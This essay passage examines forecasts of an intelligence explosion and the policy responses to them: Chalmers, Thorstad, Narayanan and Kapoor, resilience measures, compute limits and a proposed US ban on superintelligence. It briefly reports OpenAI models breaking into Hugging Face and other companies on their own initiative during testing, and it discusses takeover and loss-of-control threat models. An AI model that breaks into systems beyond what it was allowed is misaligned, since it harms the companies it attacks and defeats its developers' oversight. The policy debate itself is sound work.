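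People who die before uploading is possible might hope that a superintelligence will rebuild them from a frozen brain or from videos, writings and medical records. But Chalmers notes that if the person had an identical twin, a reconstruction from records could fit the twin just as well, so it looks more like a new twin than the original person waking up.

Integration also requires the upload to become superintelligent. Chalmers thinks a person could survive this if the changes came gradually and each stage was psychologically continuous with the one before. But by his definition, becoming AI++ would be like a mouse becoming human. If someone gradually gave a mouse a human mind, the result might remember having been a mouse, but it would probably no longer want what the mouse had wanted.

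## Acting on an uncertain forecast

People and governments have to decide what to do about superintelligence before anyone knows whether it is coming. Preparing for an intelligence explosion that never happens would waste money and might hold back useful work. Ignoring one that does happen would be far worse, because they may be unable to correct the mistake. That does not justify every precaution, since some have serious drawbacks and the chance of an explosion may be small.

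### A hundred people and a 1 per cent chance

Two of Chalmers's commentators in 2012 thought other problems deserved more attention than the singularity. Drew McDermott was more worried about environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. In *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012), Daniel Dennett called thinking about the singularity "a singularly imprudent pastime" (quoted in AirVectors). He thought it distracted people from their dependence on the internet, and asked how many governments and companies had a plan for carrying on if the internet crashed.

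Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if another is more important. If there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, he wrote, at least about a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. That would leave thousands free to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. He granted that this thinking might not improve the outcome, but said nobody could judge that without first doing a good deal of thinking.

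A rough calculation supports him. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a singularity this century, and a one in ten chance that a singularity would kill everyone. The expected loss, the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, is then 8 million lives. If a hundred people worked for a century and reduced the danger by a hundredth, they would save 80,000 lives on average, or eight for each of their 10,000 working years.

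The same numbers would not justify a thousand times the effort. A hundred thousand people would put in 10 million working years, so even if they removed the danger completely, they would save less than one life per year of work.

Britain's AI Security Institute, non-profits such as METR and developers' safety teams now employ far more than a hundred people between them. At $500,000 each, a hundred researchers would cost $50 million a year, which Anthropic spends on compute in about eleven hours. Concern has also grown. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher who stayed, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Hardly anyone now needs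 Chalmers's argument to convince them that some people should study the problem. The dispute has moved to laws and large budgets, which a 1 per cent chance does not obviously justify.

### What a lower probability would change

Thorstad thinks an intelligence explosion is improbable, and he has worked out what people should do differently if he is right. Members of the effective altruism movement try to do as much good as possible with their donations and careers, and the forecast of an intelligence explosion has already contributed to a shift in their giving from global health and development to preventing catastrophes such as a takeover by self-improving AI.

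Such choices depend heavily on the probability of an intelligence explosion. Suppose a safety grant would be useful only if an explosion came, and a donor who puts the chance at 10 per cent judges the grant twenty times as good as buying malaria nets. At 1 per cent, the grant would be only twice as good, and at a quarter of 1 per cent it would be half as good.

Thorstad's policy example is windfall clauses, which would oblige AI companies to share profits above a certain level. If an intelligence explosion were coming, a few companies might soon control most of the economy while workers could no longer earn enough to live on, and such clauses would be among the most important policies in the world. If progress is slower, they are still important but less urgent. People who hope to upload their minds face a starker choice, because brain scanning and cryonic freezing are both fatal. Anyone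 considering either while still alive would need to be very confident that a singularity was near.

Thorstad also thinks it is harder to argue that AI could end humanity if there is no intelligence explosion. A slower rise would give rival projects time to compete for power and everyone else time to react. A less powerful system would also need a realistic way to kill everyone, and even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would probably not do that. If the threat is distant, people might leave it to later generations, who will know more and have more money. Safety methods designed for the logic-based programs of earlier decades are of little use for deep learning, and today's methods could become obsolete in the same way.

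That last argument holds only if AI arrives late, and doubts about an intelligence explosion do not show that it will. Someone can reject every growth curve that reaches superintelligence within months and still expect human-level AI by 2035. Even a tenfold speed-up in research would leave little time to react. Developers have also kept extending the same basic designs since Thorstad wrote, so current safety research looks less likely to become irrelevant. His points about extinction are stronger, but an AI that could not kill everyone might still do enormous damage.

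### Harms that do not depend on the forecast

Mitchell told Riley that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had worried in the 1960s and 1970s about much of what is now going wrong with AI. Weizenbaum feared that people would treat programs as if they were human, trust them too much and give up control to them. He also worried about what people now call cognitive debt, which builds up when they let machines think for them and lose the skill themselves. The American military then paid for most AI research, so researchers worried mainly about weapons. Mitchell said they worried less about powerful companies because there was little AI to sell.

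None of these harms depends on how fast AI improves. A doctor who stops checking an AI's diagnoses takes the same risk today whether next year's system is ten times better or no better. Talk of superintelligence may add to the problem, though. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, Dennett argued that the chief danger of today's limited AI is that people might mistake it for strong AI, and someone who expects superintelligence any day is more likely to make that mistake.

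It is less clear whether talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms. Joy Buolamwini, who studies bias in AI, said in October 2023 that such talk shifts resources and legislative attention. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects similar complaints but concludes that the discussion probably has not had this effect.

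James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), argues that governments are putting their energy into rules for future systems while AI already harms workers. He describes Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices set their routes and monitor their bathroom breaks, and moderators who look at images of child abuse so that AI can learn to filter them.

His legal examples are mixed evidence for this. One, an American executive order, covered civil rights, labour and discrimination but kept its strictest duties for the largest models. Another, the European Union's AI Act, regulates present uses and has a separate section on the risks of the most capable models. In both cases officials dealt with present and future harms together. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, ending both sets of protections. People who want rules for either kind of harm may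 have more to fear from opponents of regulation than from each other.

### Remedies for both kinds of risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as earlier technologies did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that the true risk might be zero and that research could find out. For example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 because they had not yet measured its path precisely enough to be sure, and further observations settled the question, whereas no measurement could settle a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war in the same way.

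They also distrust the probabilities that people attach to AI catastrophe. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but there are no past superintelligences to count and no precise model of a future one. As a result, estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a serious problem for the donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets. It matters less for Chalmers's case for a hundred researchers, which needs only a rough lower limit on the probability.

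Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary caution would stop a dangerously literal machine early. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, the owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. This argument doesn't account for cases like the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, which did their damage during testing, before anyone had decided to trust them. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the pair's theses, including the claim that people can control advanced AI well enough without making sure it has the right goals.

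The two camps can still agree on some policies. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that would help, or at least do no harm, if their own forecast proved wrong. The table applies this test to four proposals. Open-weight models are models that anyone can download and run.

| Measure | If AI remains a normal technology | If an intelligence explosion is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and protection for whistle-blowers | Show how AI causes harm | Give early warning |
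| Help for hospitals and power grids to fix security flaws | Prevents ordinary attacks | Leaves a rogue system fewer openings |
| Open-weight models | Spread power and help defenders | Put dangerous systems beyond recall |
| Licences that limit who may build AI | Concentrate power in a few companies | Leave fewer developers to watch |

The first two measures pass the test. The remaining two help if one forecast is right and do harm if the other is, so a compromise between the camps would not remove the conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open models for now but want governments to be ready to change course. They do not oppose regulation in general. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

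In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For instance, governments could pay people to find security flaws in schools and hospitals, and screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. They point out that automated tools have been finding software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and that defenders learned to use them. But those tools, unlike OpenAI's models, did not break into companies on their own initiative. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that the American government has done little to build resilience, because doing so takes money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies.

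Some people who reject the forecast still want governments to intervene. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), Cal Newport wrote that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, but he called for intervention because he thinks belief in it makes the leading companies reckless. He compared OpenAI's hacking test to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one would avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. Newport and Hubinger disagree about almost everything in the forecast, but stricter rules for such tests would address both men's fears.

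In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) recommends restricting what AI agents may do and know, however intelligent they are. In Luuk's simulations, compulsory authorisation slows the most intelligent agents disproportionately. If a person needs ten days for a job and a machine needs one, making both wait two more days for approval cuts the machine's advantage from tenfold to fourfold. Luuk concedes that the natural delays of physical experiments offer less protection in purely digital work, where AI agents are now most capable.

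### Deciding not to build

In *Whose Singularity?*, Davis (2021) observed that hopeful and fearful writers alike tend to assume that general AI is inevitable. Chalmers came close to this view but thought a singularity could be prevented, most likely by motivational defeaters, meaning decisions not to build more intelligent machines. He wrote in 2010 that governments might use law, money or military force to stop development, but he doubted that they could do so indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not even try, because stopping would make a foreign power more likely to build such machines first.

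In 2012 Chalmers considered a proposal by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel for an "AI Nanny", a machine more intelligent than people that would stop anyone from building others until people understood the risks better. Chalmers objected that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same level, so by the time it was ready, someone would probably have an ordinary AI one level higher. A worldwide project far larger than any other might avoid this, but he was not confident that countries could cooperate closely enough. He thought someone would probably, inevitably, build an AI more intelligent than people without confining it, and he hoped that the first such system would be benign.

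Prevention that cannot last for ever may still last long enough to be useful. A ban with a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have about an even chance of surviving for 34 years, which is a long time in AI research.

O'Sullivan thinks companies and their backers create the impression that human-level AI is inevitable. Since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have been promising it within a couple of decades. He argues that such a date is close enough to attract investment but too distant for forecasters to be held to account. Investors fund AI because it seems near, researchers choose work that gets funded, and governments delay regulation to avoid putting their own companies at a disadvantage. The forecast then comes closer to being true partly because people believed it.

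This is a good account of how a forecast can speed up the event it predicts, but it does not show that the forecast is false. A company can profit from a true prediction as easily as from a false one. Some people who make this prediction also gain nothing from it, such as Coxon, who gave up his job.

In November 2026, the week after a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving." But according to Common Dreams, he also urged the industry to stop treating superintelligence as a certainty that developers can only try to make safe. He called for "meaningfully different actions" from those companies are taking now. Will Fithian, the statistician who examined METR's time horizons, pointed out that Wang did not promise that Meta would slow down or ask the government to intervene. Fithian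 proposed that companies stop training new frontier models at once, and that the United States negotiate a deal with China to make the halt international.

Wang's two statements are compatible because superintelligence may be coming whatever any one company does, although all of them together could still prevent it. A company that stops alone gives up its profits and may barely change the result, so a binding agreement matters more than "different actions" by each company.

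### Who gains and who bears the risk

O'Sullivan argues that investors will keep the profits if the promised breakthroughs arrive, and that the public will be left with much of the cost of data centres and misdirected industrial policy if they do not. He points to harm already being done in Boxtown, a working-class and largely Black community in Memphis, where Elon Musk's AI company pollutes the air.

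The largest risks are divided even less equally. If Hubinger's estimate is roughly right, a few thousand owners and employees stand to become very rich, while eight billion people share the danger. Keeping the machines under control would not solve this problem. CBS News reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told his followers that obedient superintelligences would bring the most intense concentration of power in history.

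O'Sullivan wants citizens' assemblies with real authority over contentious uses of AI, and public or cooperative ownership of important computing resources. He argues that people can decide whether the police should use AI to predict crime without understanding the algorithms, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines. Assemblies would work well for a city choosing whether to buy facial recognition. They offer much less to people in Lagos or Lima who would bear the risk of an experiment in California, so he also suggests international limits on the most dangerous research.

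### Preparing and prohibiting

*Radical Optionality*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, makes a case for preparing that does not depend on an intelligence explosion. It assumes that there is a real possibility AI will change society within ten years at least as much as the industrial revolution did, that the risks and how to manage them are very uncertain, and that governments will need years to build the capacity to oversee such AI. An agency that needs four years to hire experts and learn how to test models would be three years late if it started when the technology was a year away. The paper does not defend its ten-year assumption, but that assumption requires only a real possibility, which is hard to deny after the advances of 2026.

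The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. According to Common Dreams, the bill would prohibit developing and deploying superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until there are federal safety regulations, and create a new Cabinet-level agency. The best reason for acting so early is that a loss of control might be irreversible. If it is, waiting for proof would mean waiting until the disaster had happened. Geoffrey Hinton has said that Congress has "maybe a year" left. The pause would take effect sooner than a ban on superintelligence alone, which would be hard to apply because people may not agree that a system is superintelligent until it is too late to stop it.

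Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary if it restricts activity because of harms that are expected but not yet seen, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government. The more of these criteria a measure meets, the stronger its justification should be. The Act clearly restricts activity because of harms not yet seen, but it does not bypass normal government, since it is a bill before Congress. Whether it burdens people who are not directly responsible depends on the danger. Restrictions meant to stop criminals from misusing AI do, but if the danger is a machine that escapes its developers, the developers are responsible for it.

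Their practical objections are harder to answer. Nuclear non-proliferation has been very expensive, and governments could enforce it only because bombs require enriched uranium. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, and rivals can match the best models within months. To keep a ban effective, governments might have to control open-weight models and eventually what researchers may publish. The American government once tried to restrict encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption.

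Compute may resemble uranium more than Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, at least for the largest training runs, because a data centre that draws 1,000 megawatts is hard to hide. But any limit on compute becomes less effective as software improves. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, developers could repeat a prohibited training run two years later with a hundredth of the compute, or with a ninth if efficiency grows threefold a year. A pause might also slow software progress if Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of the measured progress depends on ever larger training runs.

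A pause would also need China's cooperation. Opponents argue, as the officers at West Point did, that the United States cannot risk letting China build superintelligence first. Leo McKee-Reid, who co-founded an AI safety start-up, replied that China worries about the same risk and that it is too early to give up on international agreements. Negotiations could test his claim without requiring either country to stop first.

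Narayanan and Kapoor also object on principle that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The forecast of an intelligence explosion is such a belief, but so is the belief that companies can build superintelligence safely, and people who reject that second belief cannot opt out of the consequences. If reasonable people can reject both beliefs, lawmakers have some reason to prefer a pause that lapses unless Congress renews it. Supporters of the pause would then have to make their case again with newer evidence, and a pause that had done no good would end without a repeal.
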